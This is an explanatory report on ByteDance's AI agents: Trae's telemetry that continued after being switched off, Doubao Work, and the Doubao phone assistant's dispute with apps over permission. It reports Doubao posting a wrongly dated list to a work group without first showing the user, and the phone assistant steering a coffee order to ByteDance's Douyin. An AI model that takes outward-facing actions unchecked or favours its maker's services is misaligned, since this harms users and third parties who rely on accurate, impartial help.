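The international edition initially attracted users partly by offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for free. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using Claude, wherever they operated, if they were more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it does not serve. Trae withdrew Claude from its international edition that November. The same month, ByteDance's cloud business released its own coding model, Doubao-Seed-Code, and added it to the Chinese edition. The model was probably not a full replacement for Claude, since by its own account ByteDance still trailed Claude in coding three months later.

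In December 2025, ByteDance reported that Trae had more than 6 million registered users worldwide and more than 1.6 million monthly users. About 6,000 people had used it to write code on more than 200 days of the year. Without a monthly figure from before November, it isn't possible to tell whether losing Claude drove users away. ByteDance still had ambitions for Trae abroad. At a conference in Singapore in June 2026, an executive from BytePlus, ByteDance's enterprise technology arm, named Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as Trae's competitors (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance takes direct aim at Claude Code and Codex at SuperAI Singapore*).

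### What Trae sent home

In July 2025 a developer with the GitHub username segmentationf4u1t published *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork*. The developer compared the memory use of Trae and VS Code on the same project, then recorded Trae's network traffic to test its telemetry, the usage data that a program automatically reports to its maker. Trae constantly sent data to ByteDance's servers, and the traffic continued after the developer switched off all telemetry in the settings. The developer reported that Trae then collected some batches of data more often than before.

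Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog* reported that, with telemetry off, Trae contacted the servers about 500 times in seven minutes and sent roughly 26 MB. The data included details of the computer's processor and memory. Those details would take up only a tiny part of 26 MB, but the amount alone can't show whether Trae also sent source code.

The cybersecurity company Unit 221B separately intercepted Trae's network traffic, examined its program files and monitored it while it ran. Unit 221B's *unveiling trae bytedances ai ide and its extensive data collection system* describes Trae continuously sending data to several ByteDance servers. The earlier finding of constant traffic therefore probably did not come from a quirk of one developer's computer.

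The Trae team replied that the data did not involve users' privacy and said it would improve the telemetry function, according to a short summary on DoNews' *Trae* page. The team also explained its rules for banning people from its online community, after the developer accused it of censoring criticism. The team's answer about privacy did not address the main complaint. People who had turned telemetry off were entitled to expect it to stop, whether or not the data was sensitive.

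Trae originally ran 33 processes and used about 5.7 GB of memory, around six times as much as VS Code. ByteDance reduced this to 13 processes and 2.5 GB in version 2.0.2.

### UI-TARS Desktop and Agent TARS

UI-TARS Desktop and Agent TARS are free, open-source programs for running a screen-operating agent. With UI-TARS Desktop, the user types a request and the agent operates the mouse and keyboard. The agent can control the whole computer or only a browser, and version 0.2.0 added control of remote computers and browsers. An agent confined to a browser can't open other programs, but it can still use any account logged in there.

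Agent TARS is aimed more at developers, who start it with a typed command and can connect it to other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. *Let AI Operate Your Computer?*, a 2026 guide to both programs, explains that Agent TARS can control a browser through screenshots, the page's underlying structure or a mixture of the two. Agent TARS also keeps a log of events, which helps developers find the step where a task went wrong.

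The user chooses the model, and the guide gives example commands for both Doubao and Claude. This choice determines where the data goes. A model in the cloud has to receive the screenshots, including any private message that is open, even if the agent runs on the user's own computer. A user with a powerful enough computer can avoid this by running the public 7B version of UI-TARS-1.5 locally.

The model decides when to hand control back to the user, so anyone who wants a firmer limit has to set it outside the model, for instance by running the agent on a spare computer with no saved passwords.

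### Doubao at the office

In June 2026 ByteDance gave most Doubao users a free "task mode" for longer jobs, as 雷科技's *豆包任务模式深夜上线！国产 AI Agent 要卷到普通用户了？* (2026) reported. On 18 August it added a virtual desktop for Windows, which gives Doubao a second desktop on the same computer where it can click and type without taking over the user's mouse. The user can watch, pause the task or take control at any time, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作任务再升级* (2026).

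*我把电脑交给豆包管了三天，现在有点回不去了* (2026), from the news site Sina Tech (新浪科技), is a reviewer's enthusiastic account of using Doubao on a computer for three days. The reviewer asked Doubao to clean up a purchasing spreadsheet with 1,543 records. Doubao wrote a Python script to do it, though the reviewer had expected to watch it edit the cells on screen. It finished in about four minutes and added a report listing its changes and points of uncertainty. The reviewer still checked the results item by item before trusting them.

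To force Doubao to use the screen, the reviewer asked it to install the file-compression program 7-Zip. Doubao found the official website, downloaded the program and ran the installer. It clicked the wrong browser button once, then corrected the error by going back. It showed a prompt when a step needed the user's authorisation, and it proposed a plan before reorganising a folder. These are sensible places to stop, but the reviewer still advised people to handle payments, deletions and outgoing messages themselves.

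A week after adding the virtual desktop, ByteDance launched Doubao Work, a separate office product that TechNode described as an agent that can break down a user's goals and keep working through complex tasks. The day before the launch, ByteDance had brought the Coze and Trae teams into the Doubao organisation. Doubao Work makes documents, spreadsheets, presentations, websites and simple apps. With permission, it also operates the browser and the computer, and it can move a long task to a cloud computer that keeps running after the user's machine is off.

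Doubao Work's biggest advantage over a general chatbot is that it connects to Feishu and can read an employee's chats, documents, meeting notes and calendar there. ByteDance promises that it can access only what the employee is allowed to see, keeps personal and company data apart, encrypts data, and logs actions for review, according to 杨's *豆包工作正式发布* (2026). When 爱范儿 tested it for *实测豆包工作* (2026), it left the access settings on existing documents unchanged and labelled its messages as sent by Doubao.

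The permission is broad, however. When the Sina reviewer connected Feishu for a later article, 新浪科技's *豆包出了个新东西叫「豆包工作」，连上飞书那一下是真狠* (2026), the authorisation covered reading and managing messages and documents. The reviewer had to accept all of it or none, and so could not let Doubao read messages without also letting it send them.

The reviewer then asked Doubao to collect colleagues' travel plans from a work group and share them there. Doubao read dozens of messages without asking any questions and posted a list with one date wrong. When the reviewer pointed this out, it withdrew the message and posted a corrected one.

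The reviewer admired the recovery, and few tools would have handled it as well. But colleagues could already have seen the wrong date, and an agent can't withdraw a payment so easily. The reviewer had asked for the list to go to the group, so Doubao did not exceed its instructions. It would still have been better to show the reviewer the list first. On 23 September ByteDance added a "plan mode", in which Doubao Work drafts a plan and waits for the user to approve or change it. This would help when the agent misunderstands a task, but a user could approve a good plan and still get a wrong date in the result.

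On 2 September the product gained the ability to control Macs and to split a job among several agents working in parallel, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作新增两项功能* (2026). At the end of October users became able to teach Doubao a task by recording themselves doing it once and explaining each step aloud, as Seed's annotators did for UI-TARS-2. Doubao saves the task as a reusable skill. A recording can last up to 30 minutes, according to 数智奔流's *AI办公从“听指令”到“学操作”，豆包工作也会录屏学习了*. Business customers also gained a choice of models from other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and can control which departments or employees may use each one.

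The same October update lets Doubao keep working while a Mac is locked, if the user turns this on. This is convenient for users who send instructions by phone, but they are less likely to be watching if the agent clicks the wrong thing.

### Overlap and reliability

In early October ByteDance merged TraeWork, its office agent, with TraeCode, its coding tool. The combined product, again called Trae, has one mode for managing agents and another for editing code. TechNode's *ByteDance merges TraeWork and TraeCode into unified TRAE platform* (2026) also lists content creation among Trae's functions. The merger left ByteDance with two products that could do much of the same work.

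新立场 gave both the same job, which was to turn 12 made-up pieces of employee feedback into a small tool for tracking them, then make a set of changes:

| | Doubao Work | Trae |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 3 min 45 s | 19 min 25 s |
| Changes | 4 min | 18 min 5 s |
| Tested its work in a browser | No | Yes |
| Passed independent checks | Yes | Yes |

Trae tested its work in a browser, found a missing label on an overdue item and fixed it. Doubao Work skipped that test, but its result was still correct and took about a fifth of the time. Most people would reasonably choose Doubao Work for a small tool like this. The extra testing could matter more in software that a company has to maintain for months, but two rounds on 12 records are too few to show whether it does.

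Longer office tasks remain difficult. On SaaS-Bench, a test of 106 business tasks that each involve several applications, ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro model fully completed about two (1.9%). *豆包工作跳入AI办公“深水区”，是新插件还是新同事？* (洞见新研社, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did no better and that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 3.8%. Claude passed 43.9% of the checkpoints, so it often did part of a job correctly without finishing it.

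Small errors add up in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 30-step task about 21% of the time ($0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$). At 99% per step, that rises to about 74%. SaaS-Bench tested the models, not Doubao Work itself, whose users can step in to correct it. Still, the reviews that reported success mostly involved short jobs with easily checked results, so they are weak evidence that Doubao can complete long ones unsupervised.

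## The Doubao phone and the dispute over permission, December 2025 to late 2026

Doubao works mostly with the user's own files and office accounts on a computer, but most useful tasks on a phone take place inside other companies' apps, and those companies may not want another company's agent there. ByteDance ran into this problem on 1 December 2025, when ZTE's Nubia brand began selling the M153 in China for 3,499 yuan, about $500. The phone carried Doubao Phone Assistant, which ByteDance and ZTE had built into the operating system so that it could operate other apps for the user. Owners could ask it to order a meal, or to compare prices across several shopping apps and buy from the cheapest. ByteDance called it a technical preview and said it was not for ordinary consumers, but *China Entrepreneur* magazine's *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (2026) reported that the M153 sold tens of thousands of units at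 launch.

### How the assistant takes control

An assistant usually connects to an app through an interface that the app's developer provides and can limit or withdraw. Doubao Phone Assistant doesn't need such an interface because it reads the screen and simulates touches.

Android normally prevents this by keeping apps apart, so that a malicious torch app, for example, can't press buttons in a banking app. ZTE exempted Doubao by granting it rights that ordinary apps can't obtain. A developer's post, *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*, discusses two of them. INJECT_EVENTS lets a program send simulated touches and key presses to other apps. CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT lets it record the screen, including windows that an app has protected against screenshots. App developers could no longer count on Android to stop the assistant from recording protected windows, though holding the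 permission doesn't prove that it did so. Qi Yingnan, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, said ZTE had in effect customised an operating system for Doubao, which made it work better than the assistants on other AI phones.

In its privacy white paper for the assistant, ByteDance says the assistant uses the company's own large models but does not name one. Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), an English translation, links the phone to UI-TARS-2 in a passage that Phala, not ByteDance, added. The link is plausible, since Seed trained UI-TARS-2 partly on Android.

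The phone runs some models locally to extract text from images, search the user's data, recognise names, check content and interpret stored photos and videos. The white paper does not list a local model for choosing taps, so the phone probably sends screen content to ByteDance's servers for that. ByteDance says it encrypts these requests, replaces the user's account and device identifiers with pseudonyms, and destroys the request data after use. It also says that it does not train models on sensitive user data and that a cloud service filters out prompt injections. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because ByteDance said it was still building remote attestation, which would let a phone verify what software a server is running.

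### Ordering a taxi

ByteDance's own example for the consumer version is a taxi to the office. Combined with the white paper's rules, the order goes roughly like this:

1. The user presses the phone's AI key and asks for a car. The key reads the user's fingerprint, so the phone needs no separate unlocking.
2. The assistant finds an address the user often travels to and opens a ride-hailing app.
3. It reads the screen, taps the destination field, enters the address and checks the next screen.
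4. It chooses a type of car.
5. **The user confirms the order.** The white paper requires a second confirmation for financial and transaction operations.
6. **The user makes any payment that needs a separate payment app**, because Doubao now blocks its assistant from operating those apps.

The second confirmation also applies to changing privacy permissions, controlling the device, legal and compliance matters, irreversible actions and health data. This is a firmer safeguard than UI-TARS's CallUser action, which depends on the model to trigger it. However, the system still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of these categories. The confirmation also has to show the details the user needs to check. If the user has recently changed jobs, the assistant may pick the old office at step 2, and the user will catch the error only if the address appears on the confirmation screen.

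### The first blocks

Within days of the M153's launch, owners reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, either closed or logged them out when the assistant operated it. Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay interrupted users with security prompts, and some banking apps showed warnings. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026).

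This explanation is credible. A scammer who controls a phone remotely also produces simulated taps, and an app can't easily distinguish them from an assistant's. Yeoh Chai Yeow, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), likewise connected the blocks to the assistant's simulated taps. But Tencent could have adjusted its controls to recognise Doubao, so leaving them unchanged was also a choice.

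ByteDance denied on 3 December that the assistant was intruding on apps or exceeding its authority. Two days later it announced limits on using the assistant to boost scores or collect rewards, on its use in financial apps, and on some of its uses in games, as reported in TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025). The games restriction covered competitive games, where automated play is unfair to other players. Automated reward collection raises a similar problem, because apps that pay people a few cents to check in every day are paying for human attention.

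On 9 December, Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, argued that when the assistant uses location, maps, a taxi app and payment to order a car, the phone's owner has authorised all of it, so it has nothing to do with hacking (心月, 2025).

### The consumer phone and its new rules

ByteDance released the consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026. Two days later, Nubia began selling the first phone to carry it, the NaviX Ultra, from 5,999 yuan. Ni Fei, who runs ZTE's device business, said the company had spent a long time on safety and compliance. The ability to operate other apps, which had been the M153's main attraction, was now only a beta feature.

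The new version came with the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets app developers allow, limit or refuse operation by the assistant. Developers can block it from the whole app, from particular pages or from particular actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input, deleting something or publishing a post. For example, if a shopping app allowed searches but barred the assistant from submitting orders, the assistant could find the cheapest kettle and put it in the basket, but the user would have to press "buy".

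The phone allows or blocks each action based on the agent's identity, the system's own safety rules, the app's declared limits and the user's authorisation, then records the result. According to 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026), the restrictions apply at the system functions the agent needs, so they don't rely only on the agent following the rules. This makes SAEP stricter than robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask search engines to stay away from certain pages, but which search engines can ignore. However, ByteDance wrote the rules, and its partner ZTE builds the phones that enforce them.

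For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only system apps, ZTE's and ByteDance's apps, and third-party apps that had explicitly agreed. The rule also covered the M153, whose owners lost functions they had used for months. Several told *China Entrepreneur* that they were no longer used to ordering taxis and food by hand. According to the same article, the M153 had come to work with about 90% of the most popular apps, despite the early blocks. ByteDance therefore gave up a lot of working automation, at least temporarily, in exchange for a clearer basis for operating other companies' apps.

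The rule for apps that never reply changed on 14 October, when SAEP's notice period ended, which is why reports seem to disagree about whether silence counts as consent. Before then, silence counted as refusal. Afterwards, Doubao would open any app whose developer had not refused through SAEP or by email, according to the terms *China Entrepreneur* reported. 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026) likewise describes the new rule as open by default, with lower-risk apps opening first, so a silent app may stay closed until Doubao reaches its risk level. Developers can still refuse at any time, and Doubao promises to respond within three working days.

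### The refusals

On 14 October Doubao published a list of 151 apps that had refused, which it expanded to 155 by the evening. The original list consisted of:

| Company or group | Apps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 65 | WeChat, QQ, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Qwen |
| Kuaishou | 14 | Kuaishou |
| Meituan | 11 | Meituan |
| Others | 38 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, banks, mobile operators |

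When apps refuse the assistant access, people can still use them by hand, but the assistant can't help with much of daily life in China, including messaging, shopping, food delivery and maps. An agent that can set an alarm but can't order dinner from Meituan is much less useful than the one ByteDance demonstrated.

By 22 October the list had grown to 166, as 凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) reported. It gained 22 names, including the ride-hailing company Didi and the recruitment site Zhaopin, but the total rose by only 15 because Doubao replaced individual financial apps with a single category. Doubao also began blocking that whole category, which covers banking, trusts, payments, online finance and lending, regardless of what the developers had declared. ByteDance thus returned to its December 2025 caution about financial apps, where a mistake could cost the most.

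SAEP has not resolved every technical conflict either. On the evening of 24 September, some NaviX Ultra owners who tried to play *Honor of Kings*, Tencent's multiplayer game, received warnings about their device and were logged out. Doubao said the next day that it had not performed any operations on Tencent's game systems, and that it had contacted Tencent but not received a clear answer. In mid-October Yicai Global still described the cause as unconfirmed. Tencent Games bans unauthorised third-party software, plugins and systems, so a phone with a built-in agent might be flagged even when the agent is idle. If that is what happened, owners lost access to a game they were playing by hand, which a refusal under SAEP was never supposed to cause.

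ByteDance is also working on an assistant that would not need a Nubia phone. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026) reported at the end of September that the product, tentatively called Xiaodou (小豆) and previously code-named Spell, was in internal testing. The phone assistant's team is reportedly developing it. An ordinary app could reach far more people, but it would not have the INJECT_EVENTS permission. To act in other apps, it would have to use Android's weaker accessibility functions, run tasks on a remote device or connect to services that cooperate.

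### Who pays for a mistake?

Companies that refused did not have to give reasons, but 吕 (2026) suggested several in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*. Messaging apps contain private conversations, shops have to deal with mistaken orders and refunds, and banks have strict rules about who can move money.

The shops' concern is understandable. Suppose the assistant orders two taxis when the user approved one. The taxi company receives two valid-looking orders from the right account, sends two drivers, and then has to argue with a customer who blames the phone. The company didn't build the assistant and may not be able to tell which taps came from it.

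Those who would let the user decide also hold the user responsible for the agent's actions, though they differ on how far. Ge Jiangqiu, a law professor at Fudan University, argues that the legal effect of an agent's actions belongs to the user, because the agent assists the user or acts on the user's behalf. Huang Yinxu of Renmin University argues more narrowly that the consequences in principle belong to the user as long as the agent carried out the instruction accurately. On Ge's view the customer would owe both fares and might then seek compensation from ByteDance or ZTE. The second taxi doesn't meet Huang's condition, because nobody asked for it.

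Ge's rule would protect the taxi company better, but it would give users little reason to trust the assistant unless ByteDance also promised to cover its errors. SAEP's records would help settle such disputes because they include the page, the requested action and the outcome. They would help more if the app company could inspect them too.

Private messages are a harder case because the phone's owner may have agreed to let the assistant read a group chat, but the other members have not. A person can also read a friend's message aloud to someone else, but an agent can do this routinely and at scale, and may send the content to a server that the friend knows nothing about. WeChat therefore has a strong case for refusing access, even when the phone's owner confirms the action.

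### Competition on both sides

Security can't explain all of the refusals. SAEP lets a developer close the payment page and leave the search page open, yet Tencent and Alibaba refused for dozens of apps at once, with a note that the refusals covered apps "including but not limited to" those named. This looks more like company policy than an app-by-app assessment. The chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. Their users' conversations may be private, but both also compete directly with Doubao.

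The companies have good commercial reasons to refuse. A shopping app earns money from the advertisements and recommendations people see while they browse, and people don't see them if an agent goes straight to the cheapest product. If people get used to asking Doubao for everything, ByteDance can also influence which shop gets the order. 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* quotes Guo Tianxiang of the market research firm IDC as saying that it would be hard for Tencent's and Alibaba's apps to connect fully with a product centred on Doubao, because every company wants to keep the initiative.

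In a test on the NaviX Ultra's launch day, the assistant steered a user towards a ByteDance app, as rivals had feared it would. The user asked for a cup of coffee, and the assistant suggested ordering through Douyin because it could not use Taobao's delivery service or JD.com, TMTPost reported. At that point the assistant worked with all of ByteDance's products but only a few outside apps, such as the ride-hailing service Caocao.

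ByteDance could not reasonably be expected to deny its own assistant access to Douyin, and most other apps were closed to it because of the notice period. Any company that wanted the assistant's coffee orders could have agreed on the first day. But the user had asked for coffee without choosing Douyin, and making Douyin the default is valuable to ByteDance. ByteDance's case for open access would be more convincing if it promised to treat competing shops equally and let rival assistants operate Douyin on the same terms.

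### Whose consent does the law require?

Supporters of "double consent" say an agent needs permission from both the user and the app. Several Chinese legal scholars reject this. Zhai Wei, a competition law scholar at East China University of Political Science and Law, argues that the Personal Information Protection Law lets users move their data between apps, so a platform should not be able to set up its own barrier. Shi Daxiao, Ge's colleague at Fudan, calls the agent a "digital double" of its user. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University adds that double consent would restrict users and make agents much more expensive to develop. These scholars' views, along with Ge's and Huang's, all appeared in one *China Entrepreneur* article that praised SAEP and quoted no scholar on the other side, so they are poor evidence of a consensus.

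Their arguments are good, but they mostly show that users may appoint an agent, which doesn't mean every app has to work with it. A customer can send a friend to collect a parcel, but the post office can still ask the friend for identification. The right to move personal data is also different from a right to have software place orders. And users accept an app's terms when they join, so someone who lets an agent into a Tencent game may be breaking those terms.

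The best-known Chinese authority for requiring the platform's consent is a 2016 ruling by the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. It found for the social network Weibo against Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken data about Weibo's users. The court held that a company that obtains user data through a platform's open interface needs permission from both the platform and the user. App companies can reasonably rely on this when an agent sends their screens to ByteDance. But the ruling doesn't settle the matter, because Maimai used the data for its own service, while Doubao is supposed to use the screen data only for the task its user requested.

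Regulators have not clearly settled it either. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other central government bodies jointly issued opinions on AI agents. 东方财富网 reports that the opinions call for managing agents' permissions, controlling their behaviour and improving the relevant laws and ethical rules. Those measures support limits such as SAEP's but leave open whether an app may refuse an agent its user has chosen.

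In practice, ByteDance has conceded much of the point. In December 2025 Li Liang defended the assistant on the basis of the owner's authorisation alone, but under SAEP an app's refusal overrides the owner's wishes. SAEP still differs from full double consent mainly in how it treats developers who don't respond, which matters most for small companies. Tencent has lawyers to read ByteDance's notices, but a solo developer who missed the email may first learn of SAEP when an agent starts using the app.
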